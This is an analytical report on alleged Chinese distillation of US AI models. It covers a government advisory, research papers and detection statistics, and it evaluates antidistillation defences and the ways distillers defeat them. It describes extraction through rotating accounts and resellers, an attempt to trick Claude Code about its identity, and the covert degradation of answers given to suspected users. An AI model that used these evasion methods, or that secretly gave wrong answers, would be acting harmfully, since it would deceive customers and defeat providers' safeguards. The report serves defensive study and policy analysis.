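The three agencies issued their advisory (CISA AA26-251A) on 8 September 2026, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names the four companies that Anthropic had accused, along with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the six have been collecting answers from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They are claiming that the government probably knew about the collection, which is weaker than claiming that it directed it.

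Reports describe a more organised operation than a few employees with fraudulent accounts. According to Help Net Security, central systems send requests through APIs, cloud companies, aggregators and other services, depending on which are available and how much use each still allows. The operators remove identifying information from the requests. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that requests automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and that the developers check the quality of the answers in case a provider has deliberately made them worse.

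Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a similar claim about Moonshot in July. He said the company had built a sophisticated internal platform for distilling American models and switching quickly between ways to access them, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

A provider would find it hard to learn about a rival's internal platform or quality checks from requests alone, so the government may have other sources, such as intelligence or former employees. In that case it would be doing more than repeating what the companies had reported, but the public cannot judge sources it has not seen. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers who responded to Kratsios pointed to the lack of evidence.

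The agencies put the total collection at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which is hard to compare with Anthropic's figures. Lambert assumed that each MiniMax and Moonshot exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that length, the 45 million exchanges Anthropic alleges would contain about 450 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. If they were mostly single agent steps with 500 tokens of new text each, Claude would have written about 23 billion tokens. The agencies' wording fits the lower figure better, but they may have chosen a cautious phrase.

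They also list models that need no special access. For example, they say Moonshot distilled gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model it could have run on its own computers without an account, a reseller or a false name.

### What Chinese researchers have published

Some Chinese researchers have openly described how they use American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a November 2026 article, which The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. According to the article, the documents describe researchers collecting answers and code from American models, companies building software to automate this, and specialist workers preparing the material for training.

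In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers and had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, translate them, which produced 10,750 training examples in two languages. They warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

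A single customer sending 200 requests a day would receive 5,000 answers in less than a month. This would not require a network of accounts, and a provider would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary use. The answers could still noticeably affect the student model, since 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough for s1.

Alibaba researchers described a more systematic method in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents would work together on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate such agents.

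These papers leave no real doubt that Chinese companies and universities have trained models on OpenAI's output. They are better evidence of this than the American accusations because the people who used the output report it themselves. But they cannot confirm Anthropic's claim about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, which concerns a different provider, a later period and a far larger collection.

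A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse an answer they have paid for once. The Chinese government encourages distillation for industrial uses, but Reuters found no government document telling companies to distill American models.

### How the companies and Beijing have responded

The accused companies have said very little about particular accounts, dates or numbers. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's letter. It had also not responded to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond to Reuters about the published papers either. According to SCSP, Alibaba did deny a separate allegation about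 the supply of chips.

When ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* reported Kratsios's accusation in July, Moonshot, Anthropic and the Chinese Embassy had made no official comment on it. Public replies from MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI are hard to find. A company can stay silent for legal or commercial reasons, so its silence is not an admission.

Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, has defended Chinese developers more generally. He told Chen and Zhang that the accusations reflected anxiety about losing technological dominance, and compared them to kicking away the ladder. He also said the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic objects that developers used false accounts to distill Claude without permission, which Tian's argument does not address. Anthropic does not dispute that distillation is common.

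Beijing has called American companies' claims groundless, according to The Insider. Chinese officials were more measured in private when US Commerce Department officials raised the subject at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. They defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

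Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection for training, according to one person familiar with the discussions. The ministry did not respond to Reuters.

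## What a provider can detect and how it can make answers less useful for training

American providers have to distinguish ordinary use of a model from organised collection of its answers, the same distinction Chinese developers asked their ministry about. A provider can look for accounts that are collecting answers and close them. It can also change the answers so a student model learns less from them. Either approach can hurt honest customers, and in the published tests most changes to the answers did little to stop a distiller.

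### Signals that accounts are collecting answers

Because a single request can look harmless, Anthropic compares requests across many accounts. Someone who uses the same wording 50 times may have a favourite prompt, but it is harder to explain why 300 apparently unconnected accounts would all use it. Anthropic looks for very large numbers of requests that have highly repetitive structures and are concentrated in the few areas most valuable for training. It has built classifiers, which sort requests into suspicious and ordinary ones, and tools that recognise how particular groups of accounts behave. Some of these check for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning.

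The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching how much each account is used and when. The table lists signals from their advisory, some taken from Help Net Security's report on it, with an innocent explanation for each.

| Signal | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | Software that answers a shop's customers at night |
| A new subscription that reaches its usage limit immediately | A programmer who signed up to finish one large job |
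| One subscription with as much traffic as a company | A programmer running several agents |
| An unusual balance between subscription and API use | A business moving its work from one to the other |
| Many accounts acting in step | A university class with a shared assignment |
| Sudden changes in identifying information | A customer who travels or uses a privacy service |

### Why an accurate test can be wrong most of the time

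Even a test that rarely makes mistakes will mostly flag honest customers if distillers are rare enough. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and distillers control 1,000 of them. A test for unusual usage catches 95% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. That is 950 distillers' accounts and 49,995 honest ones, so the probability that a flagged account belongs to a distiller is

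$$\frac{950}{950 + 49{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

If the provider closed every flagged account, it would cut off more than 50 honest customers for each distiller's account.

Suppose the provider also checks payment details. This check catches 80% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the usage test. Now 760 distillers' accounts fail both checks, along with about 50 honest ones:

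$$\frac{760}{760 + 50} \approx 94\%$$

The provider can be much more confident about these accounts, but it misses the other 240 that distillers control.

The improvement comes from multiplying the odds. A distiller's account is 190 times as likely as an honest one to fail the usage test (95% against 0.5%), and 800 times as likely to fail the payment check (80% against 0.1%). The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and

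$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 190 \times 800 \approx 15.2$$

which means about 15 to 1 that an account failing both checks belongs to a distiller.

This multiplication works only if the two signals are independent among honest customers, and often they won't be. A business that uses AI heavily may run its software all night and pay for 200 employees' accounts with one company card, so it fails both checks for the same innocent reason. If 10%, rather than 0.1%, of the honest accounts that fail the usage test also fail the payment check, about 5,000 honest accounts fail both. The probability that an account failing both belongs to a distiller then falls from 94% to 13%.

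These rates are invented, and a real provider would have trouble measuring its own. It can investigate the accounts it flags, but it doesn't know how many distillers are among the accounts it doesn't flag.

Resellers make distillation even harder to detect by combining the requests of different customers. Suppose 90% of a distiller's requests are about one subject, compared with 5% of other customers' requests. If the distiller accounts for a tenth of a reseller's traffic, only 13.5% of the combined requests concern that subject, so the reseller's account looks slightly unusual at most. Closing it would also cut off the reseller's other customers, many of whom only wanted help with their work.

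None of these signals would reveal a developer that buys logs of genuine users' conversations. A provider might identify the reseller that sells the logs, but better analysis of the requests would not help it find the developer.

Providers can also get evidence from each other. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest sharing network addresses, domains, the third-party services involved, and the volume and timing of requests. A customer who looks suspicious to two providers for different reasons is more likely to be a distiller. But if both providers rely on the same list of suspicious addresses, an honest customer who shares one of those addresses will fail both checks, so the second failure adds no evidence of distillation.

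### How providers connect accounts to a company

A provider can close an account without knowing who is behind it. To accuse a company, the provider has to show that a group of accounts belongs together, connect the group to the company, and establish why the company wanted the answers.

In the DeepSeek case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing helped Anthropic group the accounts. It thought someone was spreading the work across them to get more answers, make the service more reliable and avoid detection. Spreading work across accounts is also normal engineering, so it is better evidence that one operator ran the accounts than that the operator was hiding.

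Anthropic used network addresses and request details to connect accounts to companies. This evidence can mislead, because an address may belong to a reseller and a customer can give a false name. Details that a sender would have no reason to invent are stronger evidence. For example, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product, so MiniMax's requests presumably contained the company's name. Someone could frame a rival by planting its name in requests, but would have to do so throughout an expensive collection.

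Each step in an accusation adds uncertainty. If a provider is 95% sure that the accounts belong together, 95% sure which company operated them and 90% sure that the company wanted training data, it should be only about 81% sure of all three.

Outsiders can compare the alleged dates with product releases and test a finished student model for signs of its teacher. They would need the provider's logs to check the attribution. The provider has good reasons to withhold these, since they contain customers' data and would show distillers which mistakes gave them away. The provider could let an independent auditor inspect the logs in confidence.

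The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six accused companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, and that Liu Chang, a Chinese Embassy spokesman, dismissed it as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

### Rewording, wrong answers and shorter answers

A distiller whose account is banned knows that the provider has noticed, and can open another account. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *Antidistillation is Cheap* that a provider should instead keep serving suspected distillers, but with answers that are bad for training. The distiller would then pay for the answers and discover the problem only after training a student model on them.

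Such a defence should reduce what the student learns without making the answers much worse for customers. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, a comparison of defences against distillation, measures the two effects separately for each test. *Distillation effectiveness* compares students trained with and without the defence:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{\text{student's score with the defence}}{\text{student's score without it}}$$

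*Distillation cost* is the share of the teacher's own score that customers lose:

$$\text{DC} = 1 - \frac{\text{teacher's score with the defence}}{\text{teacher's score without it}}$$

Ideally both numbers would be close to zero. A defence with a DE of 1 does not hold the student back at all.

Jiang used Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as the teacher and a smaller Qwen model as the student. The student trained on answers to 10,000 requests, of which 3,000 were about mathematics, 3,000 about programming and 4,000 about general tasks. Jiang tested the student on MATH-500, on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval+, and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that another model scores out of 10.

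In the rewording tests, a separate model rewrote each answer with varying degrees of freedom. In the wrong-answer tests, the teacher deliberately gave plausible but incorrect solutions to some requests. Other tests kept only the final answer, without the working, or cut answers off at a maximum length.

| Defence | Student: mathematics (%) | Student: programming (%) | Student: conversation (out of 10) | Customers' loss: mathematics | Customers' loss: programming |
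|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – | – |
| Light rewording | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | about 0% | 9% |
| Medium rewording | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0% | 10% |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 8% | 12% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 4% | 0% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 13% | 1% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 24% | 1% |
| Final answer only | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 84% | 7% |
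| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 13% | 0% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 4% | 0% |

Most of the differences between the students are small enough to be due to chance. A score of 67.8% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the student's apparent improvement in programming, from 91.5% to 93.9%, comes from solving four more problems. Removing the working was the only defence that clearly reduced a score, and it more than halved the student's mathematics score.

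Rewording failed because a reworded solution still contains the method the student model needs to learn. It also gave customers worse programs, because the rewriting model introduced errors into the code.

Wrong answers hurt customers more than they hurt the distiller. When 30% of answers were wrong, the teacher's mathematics score fell by almost a quarter for customers, while the student's fell by about one point. A wrong solution may still contain many useful steps. That would fit the s1 result, where a student improved greatly even though an automatic grader accepted only about half of its training examples. The wrong answers steadily lowered the student's conversation score, but by 7% at most.

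Jiang's results have limits. The student and teacher came from the same model family, which may make distillation easier. The student was also already capable, and the main comparison leaves out its score before distillation. If it learned little from the teacher, a defence had little to take away. On the other hand, the simulated distiller sent each request once and trained on whatever answer it received, so a more careful one could have done better.

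### Hiding the reasoning

Providers of the main hosted models already hide their raw reasoning traces, and the Frontier Model Forum counts distillation from such traces among the most urgent problems. Jiang's answer-only test is the closest of these experiments to this practice, but it differs in important ways.

For customers of the answer-only service, the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. This is odd, because deleting the working from a finished response should not make a correct answer wrong. The procedure may also have lost or damaged many of the final answers. If so, the student trained on those damaged answers, and its low score does not measure the effect of missing reasoning alone.

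A hosted reasoning model finishes its reasoning before the provider summarises or hides it, so the answer need not get worse. Customers cannot check how the model reached a conclusion or see where it went wrong, but that is a much smaller loss than the one in Jiang's test.

Hiding a model's reasoning may protect its mathematical abilities better than its programming abilities, which Anthropic says MiniMax and Moonshot were after. Jiang's student model did just as well at programming when trained without explanations. Jiang suggests that a program already contains the logic of the solution, so the student can learn from the code.

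Providers may protect programming sessions in other ways. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) cites an account of Claude Code's leaked source code. According to that account, Anthropic summarises the reasoning between tool calls and silently adds descriptions of invented tools to some sessions. A model trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that do not exist. The account does not cover how well this works or whether the invented tools ever confuse Claude during ordinary work.

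### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can also change how it samples tokens from the teacher. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes choosing tokens that are still likely under the teacher's probabilities but are bad for a student to train on. The provider cannot know which student a distiller will use, so it estimates the harm with a small stand-in model.

Let $z_i$ be the teacher's score for token $i$, and $h_i$ the estimated harm to a student that trains on that token. The provider replaces the score with

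$$z_i' = z_i + \lambda h_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher answers normally. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the defence adds 0.5 to the score of the less likely one. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 40% to about 52%. The same addition raises a token with a probability of 1% only to about 1.6%, so the defence mostly affects close choices.

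Libon and colleagues retested the method with the original dataset and models. The student trained on answers to 5,231 questions from GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. The researchers considered only settings at which the teacher still answered at least 70% of the questions correctly. In the original form of the test, the method could cut the student's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the teacher's by 20%. With the stronger settings, the student did worse than it would have without distillation.

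Much of this protection disappeared when the researchers cleaned up the answers before training, which took no further requests and no knowledge of the defence. The cleanup raised the student's accuracy above the level without distillation at all five settings they considered. When they also allowed twice as many requests as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings. Recovery was nearly complete at all five when they combined a larger number of requests with an optional API feature that some providers offer and Anthropic has withdrawn from its newer models.

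The same defence can look strong or nearly useless depending on how many requests the distiller can send, how many different questions it has, and what the API lets it send and receive. Libon and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims that a defence works to specify these assumptions. They treat all work on the distiller's own computers as free, which is reasonable for cleaning up text but generous to Chinese developers when the work takes many chips, which they lack.

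They also propose a minimum number of requests that a fair test should allow the distiller. If a defence makes more answers wrong, honest customers will ask again, and the distiller can too. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, a customer needs 1.43 attempts on average, so a distiller with 5,231 questions should get about 7,500 requests. A stronger defence leads honest customers to retry more, so the test has to allow the distiller more requests.

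Measuring only the teacher's accuracy also understates what customers lose. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a test must also check whether the reasoning remains fluent and usable. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay reproduced antidistillation sampling and a similar defence, some answers contained nonsensical tokens or other unnatural text. A customer who has to read such an answer is worse off even if its last line is correct. Antidistillation sampling also slows the service because the provider has to run the stand-in model alongside the teacher.

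### Rewriting traces to mislead the student

Another group rewrote the teacher's finished reasoning traces. Unlike Jiang, whose rewording tried to preserve the meaning, they optimised the rewriting to make the traces worse for training students. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this reduced student accuracy on MMLU-Pro to about 10%, which is what random guessing would achieve with the test's ten options per question. The teacher's accuracy on the same test improved by up to 34.7%.

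If the result holds up, a provider could protect its model without giving customers less accurate answers. But Libon and colleagues count this work among the studies that tested only a simple distiller, who sends each request once and doesn't process the answers. Accuracy also doesn't measure how useful the rewritten reasoning is to someone trying to follow it.

A distiller who notices strange reasoning can discard it or switch to another provider. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore proposes changing only a few influential parts of a reasoning trace and leaving the rest coherent. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers already check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

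*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that defences can look stronger when tested straight after distillation than they are once the student model has had further reinforcement learning.

### Stylistic corruption

Ngo and Chattopadhyay's own defence changes how the teacher writes, but only for accounts the provider suspects. It relies on earlier work suggesting that much of students' improvement in reasoning comes from imitating the teacher's style.

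The teacher answers in one of four styles. It may think aloud informally, use dense technical language, turn to an irrelevant problem before returning to the question, or follow a wrong approach before correcting itself. The provider picks a style for each request so that a distiller cannot easily learn to recognise a single pattern.

To prepare a style, the researchers had the teacher answer 200 problems normally and again in that style. They averaged the difference between its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, in the two sets of answers. This gives a direction $\hat{v}$, scaled to length 1. When the teacher answers a suspected distiller, the software changes its activations $x_t$ at token $t$ to

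$$x_t' = x_t + \alpha \lVert x_t \rVert \hat{v}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, the push would be a tenth as large as the activations themselves. The method adds little computing, because the provider doesn't need a second model to choose or rewrite the text.

The researchers tested the defence with Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as the teacher and four smaller students. On GSM8K, three students lost between 9% and just over 11% of accuracy. On MATH-500, two lost 10% to 12% and another lost 5.7%. The strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost only 6% to 7%. Wandering off to an irrelevant problem was the most damaging style on GSM8K, where it lowered one student's accuracy by 32%, but the effect of each style varied between tests and students. The defence had much less effect on multiple-choice tests.

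The teacher's accuracy barely changed, so a wrongly flagged customer would usually still get a correct answer, but might have to read through an irrelevant problem or a false start to find it. Some of these styles also produce much longer answers, which would cost the customer more because providers charge by the token.

The defence also needs a very good detector. The researchers did not build or test one, but they simulated one that misses some requests. The student's accuracy clearly fell only when the defence altered at least 75% of its training answers. At 50% or less, the student did about as well as without the defence.

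In the earlier base-rate example, using both checks catches 76% of the distillers' accounts. If one company collected its answers evenly through all of those accounts, the provider would alter 76% of the answers, which is barely enough for the defence to work, so it might fail. If the provider used only the usage test, it would alter 95% of the company's answers, but it would also give altered answers to almost 50,000 honest customers, far more than the number of distillers.

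A distiller can undo much of the damage by rewriting the altered answers. When the researchers had a capable open-weight model do this, student models learned from the answers easily again, and some styles became more useful for training than before. An older rewriting program did not achieve this. Rewriting costs extra, so the defence may still deter distillers with small budgets.

### Giving suspected distillers worse answers

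The three agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". According to Help Net Security, they suggest varying the responses, limiting the depth of reasoning, reaching the correct conclusion through different reasoning steps, and making the style inconsistent. Providers could also send suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them. Once a provider has confirmed malicious distillation, it could alter the responses without notice.

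Published experiments give little support to several of these suggestions. Rewording hardly affected Jiang's student model, and stylistic changes worked only when most of the training answers had been altered. Varying the reasoning that leads to a conclusion might even help the distiller, because Guha and colleagues got much better student models by collecting several answers to the same question. They also found that a weaker model was sometimes a better teacher than a stronger one, although a less capable model will often be a worse teacher.

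The agencies also mention *differential privacy*, which adds controlled random noise to limit how much anyone can learn from an output. Help Net Security reports that stronger protection can make a model less accurate and useful, and that the agencies suggest combining differential privacy with rate limits and monitoring. Jiang considers the amount of noise required impractically large for text from a language model.

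A wrongly flagged customer could be worse off under the agencies' advice than if the provider had closed the account, because a customer whose account is closed can complain or buy from someone else. The Next Web notes that customers whose answers are secretly degraded would have no way to know. They may build a product on those answers or repeat an error to a client. A customer secretly sent to a weaker model would also be paying for something they did not receive, much like the customers of resellers who substitute cheaper models.

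The number of people affected depends mostly on the detector. If honest accounts each send 1,000 requests a month, the provider in the base-rate example would give honest customers about 50 million degraded answers a month with the usage test alone, and about 50,000 with both independent checks. Most of these answers would be harmless if the provider changed only their style, but not if it deliberately made them wrong.

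Researchers are especially likely to look like distillers because they often send thousands of similar questions about one subject and save the answers. If a provider secretly altered those answers, the researchers could publish false conclusions about its model. Help Net Security reports that the agencies want companies to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model. That protects people the provider knows about, but a doctoral student with an ordinary account might never learn of the change.

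Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures to make Claude's answers less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. It has also strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups. When the evidence against an account is weak, a provider can lower its usage limit or ask for identification, and an honest customer can respond to either. Secretly degrading the answers is much harder to defend unless several independent signals point to the same account. Even then, the provider should avoid changes that could make an answer wrong.

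## How much foreign models owe to collected answers

The more distillers gain from distillation, the more it is worth inconveniencing honest customers to stop it. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of six Chinese companies' AI development. In the Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, a US official says Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

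China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejects the accusation. It also said that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. The denial is hard to reconcile with the papers in which Chinese researchers describe training models on OpenAI's answers. The serious disagreement is about how much difference those answers made to the models.

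### Main ingredient or head start

The size of a collection is a poor guide to what a student model learned from it. Training on a thousand examples greatly improved s1, and using all 59,000 brought no substantial further gain. Yet the agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the collecting that distillation is the core of these companies' work. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, apparently for reinforcement learning, but Lambert points out that the number of exchanges was very small and thinks DeepSeek was probably setting up an internal model or running a small experiment.

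Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, shares Lambert's view that collected answers mainly give a student model a head start before it trains on its own attempts. He doubts that Chinese progress would slow much without them. A developer could instead have its model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the successes and repeat, though Millidge admits that this takes somewhat more computing.

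How much a developer saves by buying answers depends on how often its own model succeeds. Suppose an attempt takes 6,000 tokens and costs half a cent per thousand, RAND's upper estimate for running a model. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs 6 million tokens per success, or $30. One that succeeds once in 10 attempts needs 60,000 tokens, or 30 cents, about the price of one Claude answer in the earlier example. Purchased answers therefore save the most on problems the developer's model rarely solves. This fits Lambert's view that they help mainly when a developer enters a new field, but it also means that a cutoff would hurt a developer short of chips more than Millidge suggests.

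Millidge also argues that getting those first successes rarely holds developers back, and that they struggle more to build varied practice tasks, stop models from earning high scores by cheating, and deal with errors in the programs that check answers. He adds that American developers distill too, from the human experts they pay to write out their reasoning.

Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, expects a cutoff to be a temporary setback, mainly for the independent Chinese developers. He thinks China could build its own data industry fairly easily if developers were willing to pay for it. He has also suggested that letting some distillation continue might help keep a rival behind, since a student model cannot become more capable than its teacher. This is reasonable for a model that only imitates, but one that also learns through practice can overtake its teacher.

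Training the same model with and without the collected answers would settle the matter, but none of these people has done it, and only the developers could. Lambert and Millidge both work with open models and use synthetic data themselves, so they too have an interest in the outcome, though neither is accusing a competitor.

### DeepSeek's alleged teachers

The agencies give enough detail about individual models for outsiders to check the dates. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the 12 came out after the original V3 and R1, but DeepSeek later released several updates. The table shows which of the alleged teacher models were available in time for each one, based on release dates from Epoch AI.

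| DeepSeek release | Date | Alleged teachers that had come out since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both from earlier years |
| V3, March update | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 (28 days earlier) |
| R1, May update | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; Claude Sonnet 4 (6 days earlier) |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4 (43 days earlier), Claude Opus 4.1 (16 days), GPT-5 (14 days) |
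| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63 days earlier) |

(The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not the names of OpenAI products. The second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.)

The list is possible if "V3" includes the V3.1 and V3.2 updates, but it still doesn't fit the period the agencies give. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, too late to count as mid-2025. The agencies may have combined records from a longer period or made a mistake. Either way, the list doesn't show which answers went into which model.

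The dates matter most for the original R1, the model that brought China closest to the American frontier. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time to help train it. GPT-4o did so much worse than R1 on the AIME mathematics competition that R1 can't have learned to solve those problems just by imitating GPT-4o. The list does not include OpenAI's o1, the obvious American model to copy reasoning from at the time.

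DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4o's answers to train its models in other skills. The skills the agencies list for DeepSeek include legal work, answering questions, coaching, and creative and professional writing. These are valuable in an assistant, but they aren't what made R1 famous.

### Kimi K3 and the fifteen days

The timing is much tighter for Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to develop K3. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) describes Fable as Anthropic's most powerful model. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically the next day. He wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (reported by Shen).

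CSET and ASCII.jp date K3's release to 16 July. Anthropic first launched Fable on 9 June, though ASCII.jp gives 1 July for its public release. A customer who got access on 9 June would have had 37 days with the model before K3's release.

At the rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, about 640,000 exchanges a day, even 15 days would be enough to collect 9.6 million answers. Money would not have been an obstacle. Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), so a billion tokens would cost $50,000.

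Making good use of the answers in that time would have been much harder. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot must have trained most of it before Fable existed. *Kimi K3 Research Notes*, a third party's notes on Hugging Face, says that Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning to train nine specialised versions and distilled them into one. If Fable's answers went into the first stage, Moonshot had at most five weeks for everything that followed. It could instead have added a short round of fine-tuning at the end. Fine-tuning s1 took 26 minutes, but K3 is nearly 90 times as large.

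Lambert thinks that, given the timing, distillation from Fable probably had no effect on K3, though it could help Moonshot's later models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagrees. He thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly explains part of K3's ability but nowhere near all of it. After correcting for K3's unusually good benchmark results, he finds it about as capable as one might expect from a Moonshot model of that size.

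The agencies repeated the accusation in September, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3, but they did not say how much or for which stage of training. The dates make this possible, but they also make it unlikely that Fable accounts for much of what K3 can do. Xian's joke doesn't apply to the older models on the agencies' list, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, whose answers Moonshot would have had months to use.

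In his accusation, Kratsios also said that Moonshot might have trained K3 on servers accessed through Thailand, according to ASCII.jp. The servers had Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export controls cover. If so, some of K3's ability comes from American chips, and K3 would have had it without Claude's answers.

### What a finished model reveals about its teachers

Moonshot's K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026), researchers in the MATS training programme asked K3 who it was ten times on 17 July, without any other instructions, and it answered "Claude" four times (95% confidence interval about 17% to 69%). Three days later, it didn't call itself Claude in any of 40 more attempts. The researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

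Lambert explains how training on collected answers can lead a model to call itself Claude. A student model learns which words often appear together in its examples, so if the teacher calls itself Claude in those examples, the student may do so too. Lambert believes this comes mainly from training on reasoning traces.

A model that calls itself Claude may have been trained on Claude's answers, but it may also have learned the name from the web, which is now full of people's conversations with Claude. DeepSeek's V3 was known for calling itself ChatGPT, and developers now commonly train their models not to use another model's name. A developer can also replace "Claude" with its own product's name throughout the training data, so a model that gets its name right may still be distilled. A model's willingness to accept another name when told to is also weak evidence, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted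 the name Kimi in all ten attempts.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found that K3 produced Claude's full version identifiers, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", when he wrote the start of its answer and let it continue. Claude never uses these identifiers when talking about itself, so K3 probably did not learn them from Claude's ordinary conversation. They appear in the records of API requests, which a distiller would have, but also in a great deal of public code. Greenblatt also found that most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to one phrasing of the question.

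The MATS researchers also compared the models' verbal habits. The table shows how often each habit appeared in the models' answers to questions that encouraged lying.

| Habit (% of answers) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | GLM 5.2, told it is Claude |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 42 |
| The word "genuinely" | 92 | 37 | 56 | 28 | 69 |
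| A long dash | 0 | 92 | 95 | 54 | 93 |

K3 used Claude's most common opening about an eighth as often as Claude did, and its punctuation resembled GPT-5.2's. GLM 5.2, from Z.AI, wrote more like Claude when told that it was Claude, but it then used "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, compared with 1% for Claude. This looks more like a stereotype of Claude than a copy. The researchers picked these habits by hand and call the comparison exploratory.

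Models can also come to share phrasing indirectly. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to write early training data for its own model, Inkling. If Kimi had picked up habits from Claude, Inkling could acquire some of them without Thinking Machines sending Anthropic a request.

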